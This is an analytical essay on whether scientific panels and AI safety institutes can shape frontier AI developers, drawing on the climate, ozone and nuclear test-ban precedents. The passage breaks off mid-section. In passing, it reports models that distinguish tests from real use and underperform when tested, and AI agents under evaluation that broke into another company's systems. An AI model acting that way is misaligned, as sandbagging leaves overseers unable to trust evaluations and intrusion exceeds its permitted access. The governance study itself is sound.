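# Scientific collaboration as a governance tool for advanced AI

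## What is scientific collaboration supposed to do for AI governance?

Scientific collaboration, as a tool for governing advanced AI, means that governments, companies and outside researchers study the technology together and share their findings with the people who decide how it develops. Advanced AI means general-purpose systems whose capabilities are at or near the limit of what exists, which many sources call "frontier AI". A developer is a company or laboratory that trains such systems. Collaboration doesn't give anyone the power to order a developer to do anything. Any influence it has comes from changing what people know and believe. It is an open question whether that is enough to change what developers do, from fixing a single weakness to delaying a release.

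### Private knowledge, thin evidence and open borders

Developers know far more than anyone else about their models, including what data went into them, what safety problems came up during training and how they performed on internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that much of this information stays private, some of it for legitimate reasons such as security and intellectual property. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public. Outsiders cannot easily rebuild a model to check it, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

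Opening developers' files would not settle everything, because developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge from training, and nobody can yet give a firm numerical assurance that a model will avoid a particular harm. So governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, released in July 2026, warns that clear proof may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), summarising a press release, reports that the existing evidence often conflicts and may not fit local conditions.

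The risks also cross borders. Bengio and colleagues cite figures showing that American organisations produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and Chinese organisations 24.2%. People use these models nearly everywhere, so most governments face risks from systems built outside their jurisdiction. The governments that do have jurisdiction worry about falling behind a rival, much as a company that delays a release for more testing worries about its market share. But international coordination limits sovereignty, takes a long time to negotiate and leaves countries less room to try different rules, so a good case for joint science is not enough to justify joint regulation.

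### Panels, institutes and research programmes

Scientific collaboration on AI comes in three forms. A scientific panel is a standing group of experts that writes assessments for governments. These assessments review existing research, and the panel does not test models itself. Institutes carry out evaluations, which test a particular model or system for its abilities, its behaviour or its resistance to misuse. A research programme produces new knowledge, such as better ways to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or better ways to detect when a model deceives its users.

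An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both originally called the "AI Safety Institute". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also lists institutes or similar bodies in the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. As of March 2025, China had no single official institute, but researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that did comparable work between them. The paper describes the institutes as public auditors and gives as an example the joint British and American evaluation of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Auditor" is a little too strong, because the UK institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A clean result means that the testers did not find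 the danger they were looking for with the time and access they had.

Scientific collaboration is a different instrument from treaties, standards and inspection. A treaty creates legal obligations between states. A standard sets out how to do something, and a regulator may then require developers to follow it. Inspectors check whether parties have kept their commitments. People conflate these instruments with scientific collaboration because all three need scientific input and one organisation may do both kinds of work. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of safety institutes could pause the development of a model that posed unacceptable risk. An institute with that power would be a regulator that also does research, so we could learn little from its effect on developers about what science achieves without that power.

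### Five routes from shared science to a developer's conduct

Joint science has five routes by which it could plausibly change what a developer does. Each is a causal chain with one link that looks weaker than the others. Later sections judge the evidence by these routes.

In the most familiar account, scientific collaboration leads to rules by establishing shared facts. Experts from many countries agree on what the research shows, and governments accept their conclusions, disagree less about whether to act, and pass laws that developers must obey. Governments currently have little agreement to build on. Many treaty proposals would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, but the thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collect range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold spread. The step from an accepted fact to a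 rule is the least reliable, because ministers can agree about a risk and still disagree about who should bear the cost of reducing it. Major legislation also takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month.

On a smaller scale, shared testing methods let institutes in different countries compare their results. This makes it harder for a developer to dismiss an unwelcome finding as a quirk of one laboratory, or to favor the most lenient tester. Comparability is especially important because an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, leaving other governments to rely on its word. The main weakness is the measurement itself. Small changes in a test's wording can shift a model's score considerably. Some models can tell a test from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when tested. If institutes agree on a poor method, their results will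 be consistent but misleading. Even a sound score can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a novice make a weapon.

The most direct way scientific collaboration can help govern AI is for a developer to let outsiders examine a model and then fix the flaws they report. This requires no change in the law, but the developer decides how much the outsiders see and what to do about their findings. Access ranges from typing questions like an ordinary user to examining the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour), and some flaws show up only with deeper access. This approach is likely to work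 well when repairs cost little, and much less well when the right response is to postpone a profitable product.

In the longer run, working ties between scientists might make it easier for states to reach agreements that constrain AI developers. Scientists who run experiments together learn how their counterparts reason and whom they can believe, and some of them advise governments. When those governments later negotiate, they have a common vocabulary and a few people whom both sides trust. The weakest step in this argument is the one from trust between scientists to trust between states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observes that states may stay out of high-stakes agreements for fear that others will cheat in secret or that inspectors will expose their secrets to adversaries. Good relations between laboratories do not remove either fear.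 This route is also the hardest to test, because the benefit may arrive many years after the collaboration, when many other causes could have contributed to it.

Finally, pooled research could make safety cheaper. Ho and colleagues note that AI safety is a public good and that the market may therefore underfund it: a company that pays for a new safeguard bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit. If governments and companies pool money, computing power and staff and publish the results, each developer can protect its models for less than it would cost to work out the methods alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers from across the world agree should be studied, likewise holds that coalitions can often address AI risks better than single companies or countries can. However, a developer racing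 its competitors may not adopt a published safeguard if it slows the product down or annoys users. Partners also share less research because they hold back dual-use findings, which can make systems safer but can also help someone build or misuse powerful ones.

### Four models for an international institution

Ho and colleagues published their paper in July 2023, before any government had opened an AI safety institute, and it is still a useful overview of what an international body could do. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies whose conduct is at issue. The paper sorts the possible tasks into four idealised models, which new or existing organisations could take on.

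| Model | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | The UN panels on climate change, biodiversity and the ozone layer | Little research to assess; political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | The international agencies for civil aviation and atomic energy; the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering | Standards that lag behind the technology; giving states a reason to join |
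| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries; the atomic energy agency's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading the benefits without spreading dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | The physics laboratory CERN; the fusion experiment ITER | Getting access to models; drawing safety researchers away from developers |

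Only the Commission and the Safety Project are scientific collaborations in the strict sense. The Governance Organization would make and monitor rules, and the Collaborative would mainly supply technology, although Ho and colleagues suggest that access to its systems could reward countries for joining a safety regime. None of these models exactly matches an AI safety institute. Ho and colleagues treat testing partly as research and partly as a way to monitor compliance, and the institutes have had to manage both roles.

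The Safety Project's researchers would need access to the most advanced models, but anyone with deep access might copy a model or learn how to rebuild it, and developers guard those assets closely. Ho and colleagues propose restricting membership, compartmentalizing sensitive information, and varying access by task. Researchers can design tests through an ordinary remote connection. Those who study a model's inner workings need the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model. Moving safety researchers into a separate project could also leave developers, who make the decisions, with less in-house expertise. Joint appointments might reduce that problem.

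Ho and colleagues think the Commission's aim is worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubt that a commission would achieve it. They write that it "may not be able to build scientific consensus effectively", especially if it seeks broad political representation. In climate science, 234 scientists from 66 countries could draw on 14,000 papers for a single assessment. Research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse by comparison. When governments nominate the experts and the field is immature, little protects the work from political pressure. Ho and colleagues suggest that lighter advisory panels, with less official authority, might cope better with the pace of the technology. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, has since led a body of each type. He has led the Safety Report, whose independent writers have full discretion over its content, and he co-chairs the UN Panel.

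### When do governments listen to experts?

Long before AI governance was a topic, political scientists were asking why some expert groups influence governments. Haas (1992) named the standard answer "epistemic communities" in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Their members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project. They need not be natural scientists.

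Haas argues that when an issue is so technical that leaders cannot tell what their own interests are, they turn to experts who can explain it, and the explanation shapes what they then want. If experts in several countries hold the same beliefs, their governments' policies tend to converge. The experts' influence lasts when they take posts in ministries and international secretariats. Haas adds that leaders often look for help only after a crisis or shock. When the experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the issue, and the distribution of power between states constrains the outcome whether or not the experts agree.

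AI researchers only partly fit the definition of an epistemic community. Leaders are uncertain, but researchers disagree about causes and about the size of the danger, including whether advanced AI could threaten human survival. The Singapore Consensus shows that many of them can agree on what to study, which is a narrower kind of agreement. The theory also deserves some caution. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that it had developed little since 1992 and that most of the research focused narrowly on groups of scientists, in single case studies. Such studies can show how a group gained influence but are poor evidence of how often this happens.

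A second body of work examines what makes scientific advice usable. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) argues that advice must meet a minimum standard of salience, credibility and legitimacy with several audiences at once. Salient advice is relevant to a choice an official faces. Credible advice is scientifically sound and trustworthy, which officials have to judge when scientists disagree. Legitimacy matters when officials have different interests, and it requires a process that is fair to the people it affects and open to their concerns. The paper cites the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored because it did not address their questions. It also cites the early climate panel, where participants from developing countries objected that too few of their scientists took part.

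The attributes can also conflict. When officials help frame the questions, the answers are more relevant, but the science may look politically tainted. Excluding officials protects the scientists' credibility, but they may end up answering questions nobody asked. This dilemma underlies Ho and colleagues' doubts about a broad commission, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) finds that the UN Panel faces it too. In it, Tony Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

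The companion article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that efforts to apply science are more likely to succeed when they raise credibility, relevance and legitimacy together. It drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on warning the public about eruptions. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* has since applied the same three criteria to the WHO's committees. The original cases concerned subjects such as water, farming and fisheries. As far as the published accounts show, none involved a few companies that owned both the object of study and most of the information about it. AI developers are a further audience for scientific advice, and a panel that satisfies every government may still not give engineers advice they can use.

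### From Bletchley to late 2026

Governments mandated the Safety Report at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They met again in Seoul in May 2024, and that year several safety institutes formed what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The first full Safety Report came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit in February, and the UN General Assembly created the UN Panel on 26 August 2025. The second Safety Report appeared in February 2026, the same month as India's AI summit. The UN Panel first met on 3 March and released its preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. The new Singapore Consensus followed in August. On 21 September the UN Panel announced its first brief on a single incident, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI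 had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The Panel's next annual report will inform a second UN dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

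## What do the climate and ozone panels show about science changing policy and industry?

Of the five routes, the one from shared facts to binding rules has the longest track record. Governments have used it since the 1980s to address ozone loss and global warming. Worldwide use of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by nearly 95% within ten years, according to Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), but greenhouse gas emissions kept rising.

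### How the climate panel makes a report

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its members are countries, but scientists write its reports. They work in three groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting emissions). A synthesis report then combines the three groups' reports. The IPCC last updated its procedures for preparing reports in 2013 (IPCC, 2013).

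A report begins with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected officers, called the Bureau, nominate people to attend, and the Bureau chooses among them. The attendees draft an outline. The member countries then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. This step makes the report more relevant to governments, but it also gives them an early chance to exclude material. De Pryck, who observed plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, reports in *Governmental Approval* that delegations have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" in outlines, in some cases because oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main causes of warming.

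Governments and observer organisations also nominate the authors. The Bureau selects them and may add experts it knows from their publications. Each team should reflect a range of views and regions, with at least one member from a developing country and normally two or more. This makes it harder for a government to dismiss the report as foreign work, but the balance is weaker among the scientists who draft the summaries, where it matters most. According to *The Politics of Approval*, a study of how governments negotiate the panel's summaries, 14 countries supplied 60% of these scientists in the last two assessments, and the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplied 34%.

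The authors work mainly from peer-reviewed literature and must identify dissenting views that have significant scientific support. Experts normally have eight weeks to review the first draft, and governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot be authors of that chapter. Afterwards the panel publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so a critic can check how the authors dealt with an objection. The process takes years, and the newest research misses the cut-off. Authors also learn from government comments which statements will be disputed later, and De Pryck notes that this can lead them to censor themselves.

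Authors grade their conclusions by the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement among researchers. In the panel's guidance, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Where a probability would be falsely precise, authors state their confidence on a scale from very low to very high. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) values this vocabulary because it lets a report convey disagreement without forcing an artificial consensus. Still, the need for wording that everyone can support pushes a report towards its safest conclusions, so a government worried about an unlikely disaster may learn more from a frank conversation with one specialist.

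### Approval line by line

The full report, often thousands of pages long, gets only "acceptance", which means governments agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without debating each line. They do go line by line through the short summary for policymakers, which is the part that ministers and journalists read.

An approval session usually lasts a week. Delegates propose changes to the draft, and the scientists who wrote it judge whether each change fits the underlying report. If delegates disagree over a sentence, the chair sends the disagreeing countries to an informal huddle or to a contact group co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. They return with new wording, record the disagreement, or delete the sentence. Delegates can't easily override the scientists, because doing so would expose the panel to severe criticism. De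 Pryck recounts a case in which governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates became more cooperative.

Once governments have approved a summary, they are presumed to accept its findings as common ground and cannot easily dispute them in treaty negotiations. Few other international bodies give states this much control over a scientific text, and De Pryck considers this control one of the main reasons for the panel's high standing with policymakers. The procedures even let authors revise the scientific chapters after acceptance to keep them consistent with the summary.

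Governments' ownership of the summaries also brings political disputes into the drafting. In 2014 governments fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both mattered to the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Frustrated authors complained that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers rather than *for* them. Approval also doesn't bind governments. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but stated for the record that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a UN decision that would have "welcomed" the report.

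### The dispute over the next reports

Governments must also agree on when reports will appear. The current cycle began in July 2023, and Varadhan (2026) reported in October, in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, that governments had failed to agree on its timetable for nearly three years. In the six earlier cycles, they settled the timetable between seven and 23 months after the start, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff.

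Governments disagree about whether all three working group reports should come out in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", when the parties to the Paris Agreement review their collective progress. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by 2028, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. Those seeking more time argue, with some force, that small ministries struggle to review several long drafts at once and that researchers in poorer countries need longer to get their work published. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) notes that the Bureau chose the authors only in August 2025, while the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Supporters of the faster schedule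 reply that this cycle has fewer special reports than the last one, which the pandemic also delayed. De Pryck, interviewed by Carbon Brief, sees both clear obstruction by some countries and legitimate concerns about inclusion.

The four options left after the October session in Addis Ababa would deliver the last working group report in September 2028, October 2028, February 2029 or July 2029. Governments could not agree on one, even though the fastest and slowest are only ten months apart, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session. The failure also left the panel without an agreed budget for the rest of the cycle, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting explains. The American withdrawal was already putting the budget under heavy pressure, as Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) had reported in March.

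On 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had earlier said that finishing in 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the panel's announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because work would continue only under very difficult conditions. Scientists have kept drafting throughout, but the obstruction may make the reports late for the decision that many governments wanted them to inform.

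The biodiversity panel, IPBES, takes about three years to complete an assessment, compared with six or seven for the IPCC, by the Council on Foreign Relations' count, even though its member governments also approve its summaries. Early on, it adopted a conceptual framework, a diagram of how nature, its benefits to people, human institutions and the causes of environmental change affect one another. The framework allows for the terms that different cultures use, so ecologists, economists and holders of indigenous knowledge could contribute to the same assessment without first agreeing on whose vocabulary was correct.

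### What influence have the climate reports had?

The timing of the climate panel's assessments suggests that they influenced international agreements. The first assessment came out in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. The second was completed in 1995, two years before the Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for developed countries. The fifth appeared in 2013 and 2014, just before the Paris Agreement of 2015. Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* describes the second assessment as a key input to the Kyoto talks. Bommasani goes further, writing that the panel "has orchestrated broad changes to international practices".

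The evidence does not establish that the climate panel's reports led to the climate treaty. When governments created the panel in 1988, they asked it for material for a possible climate convention, so the same political concern may have produced both the reports and the treaty. Scholars have repeatedly struggled to separate the panel's effect on climate policy from the effects of prices, elections and diplomacy. Some conclude that claims of a direct causal link far outnumber demonstrations of one. There is indirect evidence of influence, however, because fossil fuel companies paid lobby groups to look for faults in the reports, which suggests the companies thought the reports mattered.

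The more convincing studies follow a single idea as it moves between scientists and negotiators. *The Politics of Approval* describes several cases in which the climate panel influenced what negotiators discussed or negotiators influenced what the panel studied. One is the "Bali Box", a table in the panel's fourth assessment that offered figures for sharing emission cuts between rich and poor countries. It shaped negotiators' discussions at the 2007 climate conference in Bali, although they eventually rejected its approach. The 1.5°C target moved largely from negotiators to scientists, who had paid it little attention before governments wrote it into the Paris Agreement and invited the panel to report on it. The report then made the target a respectable subject of research and a reference point in later talks.

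Meanwhile, global greenhouse gas emissions rose 54% between 1990 and 2019, according to the IPCC's sixth assessment. Impakter's *Why UN Climate Science Must Keep Shaping Global Climate Policy*, which argues for the panel's importance, cites a count in which net-zero pledges cover 88% of global emissions, but acknowledges that no country is on a path consistent with 1.5°C. Governments can therefore accept a scientific finding, adopt a target based on it, and still leave the underlying industry largely in place. The reports may still have had an effect, since emissions might have risen faster without them. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the climate convention's secretariat, told Carbon Brief that even a faster timetable would not change the "fundamental calculations of interest" behind climate politics.

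The climate reports also affect companies through lawsuits, which don't depend on new legislation. De Pryck notes that civil society groups use the approved summaries as evidence in climate cases, where a government's earlier consent to the text is useful. But no climate assessment has changed a large fossil fuel producer's conduct as quickly as an ozone assessment appears to have changed DuPont's.

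### Two kinds of expert on the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were drifting into the stratosphere and releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation, so its loss would mean more skin cancer and crop damage. Within a few years, American regulators began to phase out CFCs in spray cans, as DuPont, the largest producer, recounted in a position statement. International rules took until September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFC use by roughly half over the following decade.

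The signatories of the Montreal Protocol expected to revise it. The Protocol requires them to reassess its controls at least every four years, after hearing from expert panels. They can then tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without every country having to ratify a new treaty. An account from the Clinton White House credits the panels with a key role in the negotiations that later strengthened the Protocol. UNEP (1989), the UN's environment programme, presented the first full assessment to the parties. It concluded that mostly man-made chlorine and bromine chemicals were primarily responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole, and reported that ozone had declined by 3 to 5% over parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1988. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

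UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999) covers a decade of work by three panels, on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The scientific panel examines how much ozone is disappearing and why, while the technology and economics panel examines which uses of a chemical can end, how soon and at what cost. Because these two panels are separate, manufacturers' worries about cost don't affect the estimate of ozone loss, and atmospheric chemists don't have to judge refrigerator designs.

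Engineers from industry sat on the technology panel and its committees, each of which dealt with a sector such as refrigeration, foams or solvents. They had a conflict of interest, but they knew things that officials could not easily find out, and they did not all want the same outcome. An electronics company that cleaned circuit boards with CFCs had no stake in selling CFCs. If its engineers found another way to clean the boards, they could contradict a producer who claimed that no alternative existed. Parson argues that the work also helped the participating companies solve their own problems. Each round of assessment spread knowledge of alternatives, which made stricter limits feasible, and stricter limits pushed companies to look for more alternatives. In his account, this loop explains why CFC use fell faster than even bold forecasts.

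### DuPont in March 1988

Scientists returning from an Antarctic expedition in October 1987 reported that chlorine chemicals were the main cause of the ozone hole. In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and on 4 March its chairman refused. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had re-examined years of ozone measurements, announced its results. It had found ozone losses of 1.7 to 3% over the northern hemisphere, according to NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. On 24 March DuPont called for a total phase-out. The company told the government that the new findings had convinced it that the Montreal Protocol's 50% cut was too weak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. But it announced only a goal of "orderly transition", and it went on making CFCs for years.

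DuPont's own explanation makes the company look good, but there are at least three others. One is commercial. CFCs were a cheap bulk product that brought in about 2% of DuPont's sales, and a worldwide phase-out would create a market for more expensive substitutes that fewer competitors could make. This helps explain why DuPont could afford to stop, but not why it changed its mind in March, when its commercial position was much the same as it had been three weeks earlier, when the chairman refused.

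Expected regulation fits the timing better, though it is hard to separate from the science. The Protocol was already going to halve the market, and American lawmakers had been calling for tighter limits since November 1987. A producer facing this might well prefer one planned, worldwide exit to separate national bans. But the Trends Panel's results made stricter rules more likely. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that September that the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency had cited the panel when he said for the first time that countries must go beyond the Protocol. If DuPont expected this in March, it was responding to both the science and the prospect of regulation.

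DuPont may also have feared lawsuits. In the 1970s it had publicly promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. Once an international panel had found ozone loss over places where hundreds of millions of people live, the company would have had trouble arguing in court that the danger was still speculative. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible motive, but there is little direct evidence that it drove the decision.

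The panel probably determined when DuPont moved, while the treaty and the company's commercial position made the move affordable. It also seems to matter that the finding came from a panel, since the Antarctic results had already been public for months when the chairman refused. Parson argues that authoritative assessments gave scientific claims a power over policy that they lacked on their own, even when well known and verified. The March reversal fits that argument, but the Trends Panel also had new and more alarming results to report, so the case can't show how much of the effect came from the panel's authority.

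### The conditions that made the difference, and AI

Ozone was an easier problem than climate. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs, none of them depended on CFCs to survive, and substitutes were within reach. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the world's energy, and whole national economies depended on selling them. Better panels would not have removed that difference. But some of the ozone regime's advantages came from its design. Governments could tighten an existing rule when new findings arrived, and they got advice on the danger separately from advice on feasibility, which came from people who knew the industry.

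A few developers make the leading AI systems, which is one helpful similarity to the ozone case. But those systems are the core business of several of these developers, and nobody has a substitute that would let them give up the risky product and keep their customers. There is also no international limit on advanced AI that governments could tighten in response to a panel's findings.

The science of AI is also younger. The ozone panels could track one agreed quantity, the amount of ozone overhead, and link its decline to a known chemical reaction. AI researchers have no comparable measure of danger. Bommasani finds no established process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy, and notes that there is still little data on basic questions, such as what people use the models for, even though NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. An agreed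 framework like the biodiversity panel's might help researchers combine their findings, but it would not supply the missing data.

Much of that data belongs to the developers, whereas any government with the right instruments could measure the ozone layer without DuPont's permission. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that industry money also steers AI research towards commercial uses. A technology panel for AI would therefore need the developers' engineers even more than the ozone panel needed the chemical industry's. The panel would also have more trouble checking what those engineers said, because the companies that use AI models rarely know enough about how the models work to contradict the companies that build them.

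A careful assessment of an AI model may appear after its developer has already replaced the model, whereas the ozone scientists in 1988 could draw on measurements going back decades because the chemicals they were studying had not changed. The UN Panel reports every year partly for this reason, but the long cycles of the older panels also gave reviewers time to catch mistakes.

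## What did nuclear scientists and reactor operators achieve by working together?

The climate and ozone panels mostly reviewed measurements that others had already made. In the nuclear cases, scientists from rival states had to agree on how to measure something, and reactor operators had to let outsiders inspect their work. Both activities are closer to what AI safety institutes and outside evaluators do.

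### Telling a small bomb from an earthquake

In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on nuclear tests. Explosions in the air or the sea are easy to notice, but a deep underground explosion may be detectable from a distance only by its seismic waves. Monitors have to detect the waves, decide whether an earthquake or a bomb caused them, and estimate the yield (the energy released, in kilotons of TNT). An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and some stations first record a downward movement. When the event is small, background noise can hide that first movement.

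President Eisenhower wanted scientists to settle whether a nuclear test ban could be policed before diplomats negotiated one. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958, as Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Although they had records from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, they agreed that a "workable and effective control system" was feasible, and treaty talks opened that October. The plan called for 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the system was supposed to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, and inspectors would investigate the rest.

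The agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that new tests in Nevada put the threshold nearer 20 kilotons than 5. Soviet diplomats resisted discussing the new data until November, when experts from both sides met again. The two teams fitted different lines to the results:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

Here M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The lines cross at about 45 kilotons, so the teams nearly agreed about large explosions, but at 1 kiloton they differed by about half a unit of magnitude. This difference mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The Americans calculated that about 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet team's final figure was 3,000.

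Both teams had technical arguments. The Soviet scientists left out readings taken at distances where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, and an American statistician accused them of distorting the numbers. The Americans presented a theory that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity would make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Hans Bethe, one of the two physicists who defended this theory, was a prominent supporter of arms control. In the end, every scientist's position matched his nationality. Barth found no sign in the records that either team disbelieved its own arguments. The data were uncertain enough that each side could sincerely hold the view that suited its government.

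A formula seismologists reported in 1981 for the Nevada site gives a magnitude of 3.92 at 1 kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the two teams' figures. The Soviet side was closer to the truth about whether a ban could be policed. An American seismologist told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

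The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground testing legal, partly because of doubts about seismology and partly because the US and Soviet governments could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept each year. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. The dispute led the US government to increase its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold, and the research eventually resolved much of what the scientists had argued about.

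### Twenty years of rehearsal

In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to design a monitoring network, before negotiations on a complete test ban had begun. Its former chairman describes the work in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013). The group met for four weeks a year and had only two chairmen in 20 years, while hundreds of people in the participating countries built stations and wrote software. Governments confined it to seismology for political reasons. By 1978 it had a basic design for a network with more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data and international centres to process the data.

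The group then tested the design. In 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent readings to experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. A second large trial, in 1991, added a centre in Canberra and direct links between the centres' computers. Afterwards the group decided that one centre was enough, and divided the stations into about 50 that reported continuously and about 100 that supplied data on request. Sixty countries took part in the third trial, which began in 1995.

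Diplomats finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and based its seismic network on the group's design. The trial system kept running until the new treaty organisation in Vienna could take over. Dahlman writes that nobody saw the work as a substitute for negotiations or a commitment to start them. That seems right, because the group had worked for most of two decades before governments wanted its product, so its work cannot explain why they came to want it. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*, attribute the final negotiations to the halt in Soviet and American testing. But by then the countries had already run the network together and knew what it could detect, so the negotiators did not have to repeat the argument of 1959.

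As of February 2025, the treaty had not entered into force because the United States and eight other countries had not ratified it. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea had tested nuclear weapons since it opened for signature.

### Measuring each other's explosions

An earlier agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Nobody could mistake an explosion that large for an earthquake, so the dispute was about the accuracy of yield estimates. American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

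Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that this figure combined random error with a systematic one. Analysts can reduce the random error by combining independent types of seismic wave. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = e<sup>(ln K)/√Z</sup>

so two methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.6, and three give 1.5. The systematic error came from geology. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a bomb in Kazakhstan produces a stronger signal than the same bomb in Nevada. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, they got 300 kilotons.

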